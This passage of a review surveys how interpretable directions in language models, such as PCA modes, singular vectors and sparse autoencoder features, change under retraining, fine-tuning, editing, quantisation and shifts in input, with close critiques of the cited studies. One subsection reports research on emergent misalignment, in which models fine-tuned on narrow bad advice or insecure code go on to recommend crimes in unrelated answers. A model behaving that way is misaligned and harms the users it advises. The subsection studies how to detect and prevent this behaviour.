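Karkada and colleagues ran a similar test on real data. They factorised a small matrix containing only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again without the month–month entries, and recovered the order of the months. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", they recovered no clear order. The ten-word result is weaker evidence than the test on the full vocabulary, which needed no selection of words, because the researchers chose the seasonal words by how regularly their similarity to the months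 varied over the calendar.

Words also differ in many ways unrelated to season, such as gender or number. The researchers extended their model to include yes-or-no attributes of this kind and proved that the seasonal modes remain separate eigenvectors. The proof assumes that season and attributes influence co-occurrence independently, which is unlikely to be exactly true of real text.

Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) had earlier found a similar result for analogies, such as "king" is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman". As Karkada and colleagues describe it, word vectors could still complete the analogy after the removal of every sentence that contained both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen". Deleting sentences is a more realistic perturbation than editing a matrix because it also removes everything else those sentences say about the two words, whereas the month experiment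 kept all the other evidence about each month.

Both experiments suggest that a semantic mode can be stable because the evidence for it is spread over many words. If so, a distinction that few other words reflect should be much easier to remove.

### Responses to a small shift in the data

Retraining a model for every change to its data is expensive. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, instead estimate how each component of a trained model would respond to a very small change. They consider a mixture with a fraction 1 − h of the original training data and a fraction h of something else, such as computer code. For each attention head, they measure how much the model's loss rises when only that head's weights vary around their trained values. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of this rise changes with h, up to a constant factor. They prove that

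χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where φ is the rise in loss from varying the head's weights, and ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data. The covariance is taken over many small random changes to the weights, so nobody has to train on the new mixture.

A head's susceptibility is negative when changes to the head that worsen the model's overall performance worsen its predictions of code even more. Such a head probably helps to predict code. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head makes those predictions worse.

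Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for individual tokens in a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads. For each layer, they arranged these in a table of tokens by heads and applied PCA to it.

| Component | Share of variance, first layer | Share of variance, second layer | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 95.3% | 99.1% | Word endings against word starts and spaces, with all heads responding alike |
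| PC2 | 1.8% | 0.4% | Repeated sequences against word endings |
| PC3 | 0.7% | 0.1% | Closing brackets, less clearly |

PC2 accounts for very little variance, but it separates the heads of the induction circuit from all the others. The heads in this circuit work together to continue repeated sequences, for example by predicting "Art" after "Prior" when "Prior Art" has already appeared in the text. The same separation appeared in all four models trained from different seeds, even though the circuit used different heads in each. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because if PC2 gave the eight heads of a layer random signs that were not all the same, it would match a particular split only once in 127 times.

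They also repeated the analysis for one model, using ten separate draws of 20,000 tokens from each dataset, and the components varied little. This is weaker evidence, because sampling error is likely to be small in a table with hundreds of thousands of rows and only eight columns. The rank of a mode was less stable than its content. When the researchers applied PCA to the susceptibilities for whole datasets over the course of training, the induction heads stood out in PC3 instead of PC2.

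None of the three components is semantic in the sense of separating animals from plants. In the follow-up, *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) found finer distinctions by clustering the responses instead of ranking directions by variance. They calculated Pythia-14M's susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context, removed the uniform mode and grouped tokens with similar responses into 510 clusters. One cluster contains months and seasons, and another contains "people" and other plural nouns for groups. Many others group tokens by grammar or formatting, such as opening brackets before multiple-choice options. About half of the clusters (259) matched a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the larger Pythia-70M.

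Gordon and colleagues then checked whether tokens from the same cluster also had similar responses in Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They used conductance, roughly the share of a cluster's connections to similar tokens that lead outside the cluster. Conductance was clearly below 1 in every model and about 1 for random sets of tokens. But random sets are a weak baseline, and clustering the larger models from scratch produced only 241 to 358 clusters. The Pythia models also learn from the same collection of text, so this test is better evidence about changes in model size than about changes in training data.

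Another limitation is that susceptibilities describe only the initial response to a shift, so removing an entire topic from the training data could have quite different effects. Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't fully understand how the random sampling settings affect their estimates.

### Refitting the tool to the same model

Running PCA twice on the same matrix gives the same modes, apart from their signs and the arbitrary axes of degenerate groups. SAEs and independent component analysis (ICA) start from random values and can reach different solutions on different runs. If the model and the data stay the same, any difference between two fits comes from the fitting method.

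Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs trained on identical activations in the same order. They matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other and counted the pair as shared if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature reappeared. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M at each of several sparsity levels. Most of these SAEs were TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active per token. Others used an L1 penalty, which discourages large activations.

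| Model | Type of SAE | Features that recur | Where they recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | TopK, 131,000 features | 30% | One other run |
| Pythia-160M | TopK, 32,768 features | 42% | One other run |
| GPT-2 | TopK, 64 active | 52% | Nearly every other run |
| GPT-2 | L1 penalty, about 62 active | 81% | Nearly every other run |
| Pythia-70M | TopK, 64 active | 64% | Both other runs |
| Pythia-70M | TopK, 128 active | 56% | Both other runs |
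| Pythia-70M | TopK, 256 active | 3% | Both other runs |

A cosine of 0.7 allows two matching features to point about 46 degrees apart, but it is far above chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the best match for a given direction among 131,000 random ones has a cosine of about 0.07. The rows differ widely, so SAEs have no single reproducibility rate. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduce the overlap. The SAE with an L1 penalty is much more reproducible, but it explains less of the variance in GPT-2's activations (83%, compared with 89% for the TopK SAE).

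The collapse at 256 active features may occur because Pythia-70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so an SAE that can combine 256 directions for every token has many ways to reconstruct them. Only 21% of the SAE's features were active often enough to analyse, and about 16% of those were stable.

Longer training reduces the share of features that almost never reappear, but in GPT-2 this share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many of these unstable features are different axes for the same subspace. They took the directions of the unstable features in one SAE and found their strongest modes by SVD. These modes captured the unstable features of the other SAEs nearly as well as those of the original SAE.

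A synthetic example shows how this can happen. The researchers built data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, while the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane was much easier to recover than the individual directions in it, as with a pair of degenerate modes.

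The evidence from GPT-2 is less conclusive. The unstable features have an effective rank of 59 to 65% of the available dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any direction on average. Comparing only a few modes is more informative because chance overlap is small. Even then, the features of different SAEs might overlap simply because the activations vary most in certain directions. Gerasimov and colleagues say their explanation need not apply to every unstable feature.

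Lim and colleagues measured how crowded each feature was by its average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, since a crowded region should leave more freedom to choose different directions. The extra neighbours that could pass for a match don't fully explain this result, because the activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, while those of the second-best matches were almost uncorrelated. Intuitions from the spectral gap therefore don't transfer directly to SAEs, whose directions depend on sparsity and not on an ordering by variance.

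Stability is somewhat related to meaning. When a language model described the features in GPT-2, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32% respectively. But a convincing description is not evidence that a feature will recur. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also received good scores for their descriptions, although few of their features were stable. Paulo and Belrose found features with accurate descriptions that occurred in only one of nine SAEs.

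ICA was more reproducible in a narrower test. Myntti and colleagues used sentence pairs in English and each of ten other languages, and fitted ICA eight times for each language in each of four embedding models. They tracked the component with the largest average difference between the two languages. It recurred reliably for all ten languages in two of the models, for nine in the third and for seven in the fourth. For Ukrainian in the model bge-m3, six runs produced one component and the other two produced a different one, which suggests two competing solutions. The researchers had chosen models and data with a clear language component, so these results don't show that ICA components are stable in general.

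### Training the model again

A new training run can change the model itself. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of Pythia models trained from five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. This comparison uses no SAE or other fitted tool, so the differences must come from the models.

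| Training steps | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Little change, with nearly uniform predictions |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply as the models learn how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply as they begin to use context |
| After 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models, barely changes in the smallest |

The models' predictions improved throughout training, so models can get better while becoming less alike. The smallest models ended up about as different from each other as they were before training. The models agreed most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less across seeds on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they disagreed more on rare tokens at the end of training than at the start.

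This matters for semantic modes because distinctions such as animal versus plant mainly concern nouns. But two models could separate animals from plants in the same way and still assign different probabilities to "canary", so disagreement about the next token doesn't show that their modes differ. To test whether the modes differ, researchers would have to compare their patterns over a fixed list of words, because the coordinates of separately trained models don't correspond.

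To separate the two sources of instability, researchers need to train several models and fit the tool several times to each. Disagreement between fits to the same model measures the tool's instability, and only additional disagreement between models can be due to training. For instance, two SAEs fitted to the same Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, so the same overlap between SAEs fitted to two separately trained copies would not be evidence that the copies differed. PCA makes the comparison easier because only the sample has to vary between fits. The recurrence of the induction circuit in PC2 is therefore fairly good evidence that the four small transformers had something in common.

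None of these experiments retrains a large transformer on edited text and then tracks its named modes. Researchers could start with the months by removing every sentence that mentions two different months, training several models on the remaining text, and comparing them with models trained after removing equally many random sentences. Differences between seeds within each group would show how much the circle varies with the seed alone. The theory predicts that the circle would survive unless the researchers also removed the links between months and seasonal words. A transformer might behave differently because it learns from word order as well as co-occurrence, so lists such as "January, February, March" may affect it more than they affect word vectors.

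## Experiments that change the weights of a trained model

A trained model keeps the same coordinate system when researchers fine-tune it, edit it or add noise to its weights, so they can directly compare the directions of its modes before and after the change. Most such studies track the singular vectors of the weight matrices. Only a few track the modes of the activations, which can respond very differently to the same change.

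### Weight modes and activation modes

Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by a 2 × 2 matrix W with 1.01 and 0.99 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inputs have variance 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. Replacing the zeros with 0.01 turns the singular vectors of W by 22.5 degrees, because its singular values are nearly equal. But PC1 of the layer's outputs turns by only 0.7 degrees, because it depends mostly on the inputs. Conversely, if fine-tuning changes an early layer, the modes of later layers' outputs can turn even if the later layers' weights stay the same, because their inputs have changed.

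For the weights themselves, Wedin's theorem limits the turn. Let ΔW be the tuned matrix minus the original one. Suppose the tenth singular value of the original is 20, the eleventh is 19, and the largest singular value of ΔW is 0.1. The subspace of the ten strongest modes then turns by an angle θ with

sin θ ≤ 0.1 / (20 − 19 − 0.1) = 0.11

which is at most 6.4 degrees. For a change of 0.3 the limit is 25 degrees, and from 0.5 upwards there is no limit. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, apply the theorem to fine-tuning but leave out the last term of the denominator, which would give 5.7 and 17 degrees. Their version is false in general, although the difference hardly matters for small updates.

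### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it generates its own answers, and a reward, such as an automatic check of correctness, determines which ones become more likely. Zhu and colleagues compared the strongest singular subspaces of the weights before and after training. In Qwen3-8B, RL rotated these subspaces only slightly, much less than SFT did. They found the same difference between two versions of Qwen3-14B with similar mathematics scores, one tuned only with SFT and the other only with RL.

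Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, give figures in degrees for a representative layer of Qwen3-8B. They also study on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model guides every token of the answers the student writes.

| Training | Starting point | Principal angles | Relative change in singular values | Weights without visible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
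| SFT | Base model | Above 10° | About 10⁻³ | 8.1% |
| On-policy distillation | SFT model | About 1° | About 10⁻⁴ | 51.6% |
| RL | SFT model | Below 0.5° | About 10⁻⁵ | 77.2% |

By Wedin's theorem, a 10-degree turn requires an update at least 15% as large as the spectral gap. The angles may be smaller under RL simply because RL changes the weights less. Comparing each update with random updates of the same size would show whether RL also avoids the dominant modes.

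Both teams marked the 30% or so of weights that contribute most to the strongest modes, and report that visible changes under RL fell on these weights less often than chance would predict. Rounding accounts for part of this. In the common bfloat16 number format, the smallest change a weight can register grows with the weight's size, so an update that changes a small weight can be rounded away in a large one. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparently unchanged weights began to change.

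Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, report a conflicting result for Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The principal angles start at 25 to 30 degrees and rise towards 90, with almost identical curves for SFT and RL. But the study used all the singular vectors, not just the strongest, so the angles don't describe the dominant modes. The rise is also automatic, because principal angles are sorted in increasing order. The RL runs started from the SFT model, so if both models were measured against the original, the RL curve would include the rotation caused by SFT, and the two curves would nearly coincide whenever RL added little. The paper still contains notes on unfinished work, so it is weak evidence against the other two studies.

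The same paper links the rotation of singular vectors to forgetting. The models learned a card game in which jacks, queens and kings count as 10, and the test changed their values to 11, 12 and 13. Llama's accuracy under the new rule peaked at 17.5% early in SFT, fell to 9.0%, and recovered to 15.4% after RL. Restoring the original singular vectors for the top 20% of singular values, while keeping the tuned singular values, recovered 70 to 80% of the performance. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, likewise concludes that forgetting and recovery are associated with rotation of the singular vectors, since the singular values barely change.

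This evidence is weaker than it looks. If the singular values barely change, restoring the original singular vectors nearly restores the original weights, so the recovery is expected. Stable singular values are also normal for a small update. An update to an n × n matrix has n² coefficients in the basis of the original singular vectors, and only the n on the diagonal affect the singular values to first order. For a random update with n = 4,096, these diagonal coefficients make up about 1/64 of the Frobenius norm, and nearly all the rest of the update rotates the singular vectors.

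The measured change also depends on how researchers match the vectors. *ISO* (2026) pairs the first singular vector before training with the first one after it, the second with the second, and so on. Under RL the pairs stay close, but under SFT many become nearly perpendicular. The SFT result is compatible with a subspace that turns by only about 10 degrees, because modes of similar strength can mix or swap places within it. *ISO* also warns that unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. None of these studies labels the singular vectors or checks what they respond to, so their results are evidence of stable geometry under RL but not of stable meaning.

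### New modes under low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is the update:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

The rank r limits the update to r modes, and α sets its scale. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for singular vectors of W whose cosine with every singular vector of W₀ is below a threshold, and called them intruder dimensions. The singular vectors of W₀ on the same side of the matrix span the whole space, so an intruder dimension is still a combination of old modes, but it is spread thinly over many of them. The threshold has to be fairly low to distinguish this from ordinary mixing, because a vector that mixes two old modes equally has a cosine of only 0.71 with each.

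They examined the ten strongest singular vectors of each weight matrix. In LLaMA2-7B, LoRA produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256, but a mathematics model with LoRA rank 2,048 had none. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any, even at thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. This fits with the near-perpendicular pairs in *ISO*, because the search for intruder dimensions compares each new vector with all the old ones, so a vector that has only changed position in the order of strength still has a match.

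Models with more intruder dimensions tended to forget more. In RoBERTa, a smaller language model, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the loss on text like the original training data. In LLaMA2-7B, its correlation with forgetting was 0.59. In neither model was it significantly correlated with accuracy on the new task.

The latest version of *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (NeurIPS 2025) tests whether these modes cause forgetting. The researchers reduced the singular value of the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix. In one LLaMA2-7B model, reducing it to 30% of its original value cut forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on mathematics by 0.1%. As a control, they weakened original singular vectors of similar strength, and forgetting increased. This control is lenient, because weakening an original mode removes something the model learned before fine-tuning,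 while weakening an intruder removes part of the update. Shrinking other parts of the update by the same amount would be a stricter comparison. The experiment also doesn't show what the intruder dimensions represent.

The update to a weight matrix has its own modes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the modes of rank-16 updates in eight Llama and Qwen models. At small learning rates, the update's subspace rotated much faster under RL than under SFT. This is consistent with the small angles under RL, since an update can keep changing direction while remaining too weak to rotate the dominant modes of the full matrix.

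To find the cause, Liu and colleagues changed SFT into RL one step at a time. Training on the model's own correct answers instead of the example answers made little difference. Subtracting the average reward of all answers to the same question from each answer's reward made the update behave as it does under RL. In their theoretical model, this subtraction cancels much of the signal that the answers share. The shared signal would otherwise keep successive updates pointing in similar directions.

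*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compared the weight updates from different training methods by measuring the angles between the subspaces spanned by their ten strongest output directions in each of 144 attention matrices. The median smallest angle was 6.7 degrees between SFT and training on the model's own correct answers, and 54.6 degrees between SFT and direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 2,000-dimensional space would have a smallest angle of about 82 degrees, so even the second pair of updates probably overlap somewhat. The largest of the ten angles was 36 degrees for the first pair and 90 for the second.

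### Editing facts, adding noise and rounding

Knowledge editing changes single facts in a model by altering its weights directly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, first tested which modes of LLaMA3-8B's feedforward matrices are most sensitive. They sorted the modes by strength into ten bands, each with a tenth of the sum of the singular values. For each band, they added a random perturbation

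Δ = Σ αᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

where j runs over the modes in the band, i over all modes, and the αᵢⱼ are random numbers. The perturbation therefore affects only inputs along the band's directions. They scaled every perturbation to the same Frobenius norm and measured the model's scores on GLUE, a set of language tasks. Perturbing the strongest two bands sharply reduced the scores, while perturbing the weakest three had little effect.

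The comparison is somewhat biased toward this result, because the strong bands contain fewer modes. If the strongest band had 50 modes and the weakest 600, perturbations with the same Frobenius norm would have a spectral norm nearly three times as large in the strongest band as in the weakest. In a companion finding, a model rebuilt from only the strongest modes, up to 5% of the sum of the singular values, kept 62.6% of its original performance. This figure needs a baseline, because guessing would keep 62.5% on a two-choice task where the full model scores 80%.

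Zhang and colleagues then made 2,000 edits in 20 rounds with a standard method. The scores were stable at first, fell after round 10 and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. The dominant singular vectors gradually turned until they were nearly perpendicular to the originals. But the similarity between the dominant parts of the old and new matrices dropped sharply only after about round 15, when the scores were already falling. The collapse may have begun outside the dominant parts, or the similarity measure may respond late because the strongest modes dominate it.

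Their better evidence comes from a filter that removes the parts of an edit that involve dominant input or output directions. With the filter, the same editing method reached a success rate of 83% after 10,000 edits on one dataset, while the unfiltered method deteriorated rapidly. Protecting the dominant directions helps, but the filter also makes the edits smaller. Testing a filter that removes randomly chosen directions would show how much of the benefit comes from the smaller edits.

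Random noise is a simpler perturbation, but the available evidence is about performance rather than modes. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added Gaussian noise to their weights. The same amount of noise damaged a model's predictions more the longer the model had trained. This could happen even if the noise turned the modes equally far in every model, for example because a model trained for longer relies on more of them.

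Perturbation theory can roughly predict how quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, affects the modes. The figures below assume independent rounding errors in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and are relative to the root-mean-square singular value. The 4-bit row also assumes that the weights have a bell-shaped distribution and are rounded to 16 evenly spaced levels up to three standard deviations from zero.

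| Format | Spectral norm of the error | Typical coupling between two modes |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.3% | 0.002% |
| 4 bits | 23% | 0.2% |

In a random matrix of this size, neighbouring singular values are about 0.05% apart on average. Rounding to bfloat16 would therefore rotate a typical weak mode by a few degrees, while rounding to 4 bits would mix it thoroughly with its neighbours. A strong mode with a gap of 100% would rotate by at most 17 degrees even at 4 bits. Real quantisation errors may be correlated, which could change these estimates. The estimates also don't predict whether a mode of the activations keeps its meaning.

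### From the weights to the activations

Wedin's theorem can also bound how far the modes of a layer's activations rotate, but only if we know how much the activations change. Small changes to many layers can add up. Suppose that updating each of 32 layers adds an error to the activations of 0.1% of their largest singular value, and that each layer multiplies the errors it receives by a gain g. Suppose also that the gap below the modes of interest is 30%.

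| Gain per layer | Error after 32 layers | Limit on the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.2% | 7° |
| 1.1 | 20% | None |

A transformer has no single gain, because its layers are nonlinear. Suppose an attention head gives two tokens scores of 100 and 101, so that the second receives 73% of the attention. Raising the first score by 2%, to 102, reverses the proportions, and the head then copies mostly from the first token. The bound for each weight matrix remains valid, but it doesn't guarantee that the activation modes are stable.

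Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct to translate between English and one of four Indian languages, with a separate copy for each direction. They then compared how often each neuron in the feedforward layers was active. The cosine between two models' activity rates was typically above 0.98, which they interpret as evidence that the models use largely the same neurons. This value needs a baseline because the rates are all positive, so their cosine can be high even if they are unrelated. For example, two unrelated sets of rates with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 would have a cosine of about 0.96.

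Despite this overlap, the strongest activation directions in the upper layers diverged substantially for target-language text. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) showed the same pattern in the last layer.

| Direction of translation | CKA with the original model | Average CKA with the models for the other languages |
|---|---|---|
| English to Hindi | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| English to Bengali | 0.29 | 0.25 |
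| English to Tamil | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| English to Telugu | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Each language to English | 0.69–0.82 | 0.78–0.89 |

On the English source text, by contrast, models translating out of English had a CKA above 0.95 with one another even in the last layer. The divergence is therefore specific to the language the model translates into.

This matters for model merging, which combines the weights of several fine-tuned models into one. Merging the four models that translate into English gave average scores of 46 to 49 on chrF, a measure of translation quality from 0 to 100, compared with 32 for the original model. Merging the four that translate out of English gave at best 24, compared with 23 for the original model and about 52 for the separate fine-tuned models. Gain and colleagues attribute the failure to the mismatched directions. Restoring the upper layers from the target language's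 fine-tuned model improved the translations, which supports this explanation. But merging worked better for German, French, Arabic and Ukrainian, which the original model already translated fairly well, so the original model's weakness in the other languages also contributed. Gain and colleagues show that the geometry of the activations changed, but they don't identify what the individual directions encode.

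### A persona subspace that precedes fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow task starts behaving badly in many other situations. For instance, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start recommending crimes in answer to unrelated questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, asked whether the training creates a new mode for this behaviour or uses one that the model already has.

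To find the subspace in the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf had the model read each answer twice, once with a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as carefully cautious. For each answer, the difference in activations between the two readings, averaged over the answer's tokens, gave one row of a matrix. The four strongest modes of this matrix formed the persona subspace for a domain such as medicine or finance. Because these modes come from a deliberately chosen contrast, they may not be dominant in the model's ordinary activations.

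The subspaces of four unrelated domains had an average overlap of 0.513, measured as the mean squared cosine of their principal angles. Two random subspaces would have an overlap of 4/5,120 = 0.00078, so the observed value is 657 times as large. Subspaces computed from activations can easily exceed this baseline, because activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions. Subspaces built in the same way from a contrast in writing style overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801. High overlap alone therefore doesn't show that a subspace is related to misalignment.

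Nadaf therefore checked whether the persona subspace was just part of the style subspace. Using eight-dimensional versions of each that were shared by all the domains, the overlap was 0.182, so about 82% of the persona subspace lies outside the style subspace. The overlap is still more than 100 times the random value, which indicates that the two are related.

The next experiments tested the subspace's effect on behaviour:

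| Change | Broadly misaligned answers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% | – |
| The same, with the subspace removed from the activations during training | 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Adding the subspace to the original model, without training | Up to 45.4% | No misalignment with a random vector |
| Fine-tuning with the subspace removed from the weight updates | 26.6% | 26.7% without removal |

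The last row shows why weights and activations need separate tests. Preventing the weights from changing along the subspace made no difference, but removing the subspace from the activations prevented the behaviour completely. This removal also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice in the narrow domain, so it may have blocked bad characters in general. The random subspace had the same number of dimensions but not the same share of the activations, so it is a lenient control. All the results come from one model.

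Three models fine-tuned separately on medical, financial and sports advice shifted their activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random updates. Nadaf also tried to delete the subspace from a fine-tuned model by editing the weight matrices that write to the residual stream. When Nadaf repeated the extraction after the edit, about 97% of the new subspace lay inside the one the edit was meant to remove, and adding it to the activations caused misalignment at the same strength as before. This is evidence that the subspace's meaning is stable as well as its geometry, because the same contrast between prompts identified it after the edit and it had the same effect on behaviour. But the edit was a weak test, because the weight directions it changed overlapped little with those that produce the misalignment.

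## Experiments that change the input

A model's activations change whenever its input text changes, even if its weights stay the same. Some of these changes are accidental effects of wording or noise, but others are correct, because a word's meaning depends on its context.

### One item or the whole set

An experimenter can compute the modes from a reference set, keep them fixed and measure how one item's scores change when the item is edited. If rewriting a sentence changes its activation from x to x′, its score on mode j changes by vⱼᵀ(x′ − x). Alternatively, the experimenter can change a whole set of inputs, run a new decomposition and compare the new modes with the original ones.

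Scores on the fixed modes and newly computed modes can respond differently to the same change in input. If the same opening phrase shifts every activation by the same vector, the scores change, but the new modes match the old ones because the mean is subtracted. If a context makes animals and plants more alike, the mode that contrasts them can rank below the two fine modes without changing direction, as in the earlier four-word example. Replacing biology texts with contracts can change the modes of the set, even though any given sentence still produces the same activation.

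| Change | Set-up | Measure | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Several rewordings of each sentence | Share of each mode's variance that comes from the sentence, not the wording | Equally small edits that change the meaning |
| Translation | The same text in every language | Share of the translation difference inside a subspace | PCA without language labels, random subspace |
| Added context | The same words after different texts | Word scores and modes at every layer | Irrelevant text of equal length |
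| Noise in the embedding | Random vectors of several sizes added to the input | Growth of the change along each mode | Equally large noise in chosen directions |
| New domain | Texts from two fields, cut to equal length | Angles between subspaces, variance the old modes still capture | Two samples from the same field |

For paraphrases, let B be a mode's variance between sentences and W its variance among rewordings of one sentence. The ratio B/(B + W) is close to 1 if the mode varies mostly with content and close to 0 if it varies mostly with wording. The ratio doesn't depend on the mode's total variance, so it can also identify weak but reliable modes.

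### Translating the same problem

Punglia and colleagues used the translation design in experiments with mathematics problems in eleven languages. They built one language subspace from the average activation of each language and another from the differences between translations of the same problem. On held-out problems, ten directions captured a smaller share of the translation difference towards the middle of the network and a larger share again near the output. At the lowest point on the second set of problems, the subspace built from averages captured 24 to 45% of the difference, depending on the model, and the one built from translation differences captured 30 to 46%.

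Next, Punglia and colleagues removed each subspace from the activations at one middle layer and tried to identify the language with linear classifiers. They trained one classifier before the removal and another after. The table gives the accuracy of the first. Guessing would give about 9%.

| Model | Language averages removed | Translation differences removed | Plain PCA removed | Random subspace removed |
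|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 44.1% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 49.4% | 29.1% | 100% |

The classifiers trained after the removal were at least 99.7% accurate in every test, so plenty of information about the language remained even though the removal disrupted the directions that the old classifiers used. One likely reason is that the subspaces came from one set of problems and the classifiers worked on another, where more than half of the translation difference lay outside the subspaces. Plain PCA uses no language labels but disrupted the old classifiers about as much, so this disruption isn't evidence that a subspace is specific to language.

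The researchers also tested whether editing the subspaces helps Qwen2.5-7B solve problems. In 37 configurations, they weakened the language component of the prompt's activations in the middle layers and strengthened it in the upper layers.

| Edit | Correct answers | Answers in the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Ten directions from the averages, half strength | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
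| One direction from the averages, full strength | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The edit that produced the most correct answers often made the model reply in a different language. Putting the worked examples and the answer cue in Chinese, without any edit, had a similar effect. Accuracy in nine other languages rose by 3.4 percentage points, while the share of answers in the right language fell by 95 points. The limit of 512 tokens per answer may also have contributed to the higher accuracy. Without any edit, 79% of the Telugu answers reached this limit, so switching to a language that needs fewer tokens could raise accuracy simply by letting the model finish its answers.

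The single-direction edit improved the combined score by only 1.6 points, and Punglia and colleagues chose it using the same problems they used to evaluate it. The edit needs a test on new problems.

### When a prompt gives words new relations

Translation preserves content, so a mode that represents content should remain stable when the input is translated. Added context can change what a word means, in which case its representation should change too. For example, once a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, Gemma 2 2B's representations of the months form a more circular arrangement from layer to layer. Similarly, the position of a chat model's activations along the Assistant Axis depends on the user's latest message.

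Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a much larger reorganisation in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4 × 4 grid and took a random walk across it to produce a list in which consecutive words were always neighbours on the grid. Llama-3.1-8B then read the list. They averaged each word's activations over its recent occurrences and ran PCA on the averages. After enough steps of the walk, the first two components in a late layer showed the grid.

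They measured the fit with the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbours have similar vectors:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Splitting the vectors into modes gives E = Σ σₖ²E(uₖ), where E(uₖ) is the energy of the pattern of mode k. For fixed strengths, the energy is therefore lowest when the strongest modes have the smoothest patterns over the graph. On a ring, the smoothest non-constant patterns are the sine and cosine waves that go round once, which also place the months on a circle.

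The new structure does not always become dominant. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a shuffled ring, PC1 and PC2 still showed the usual order of the week, and the shuffled ring appeared in PC3 and PC4. Yet with enough context, the model predicted the shuffled neighbours well. Someone comparing only the first two components would have missed the change.

This example needs a comparison with the same components before the walk. If the days have the same kind of symmetry as the months, PC3 and PC4 should contain waves that complete two cycles per week. Plotting one wave against the other places days that are three apart next to each other, so a shuffled ring linking those days could appear in PC3 and PC4 without any context.

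### Is the new geometry used?

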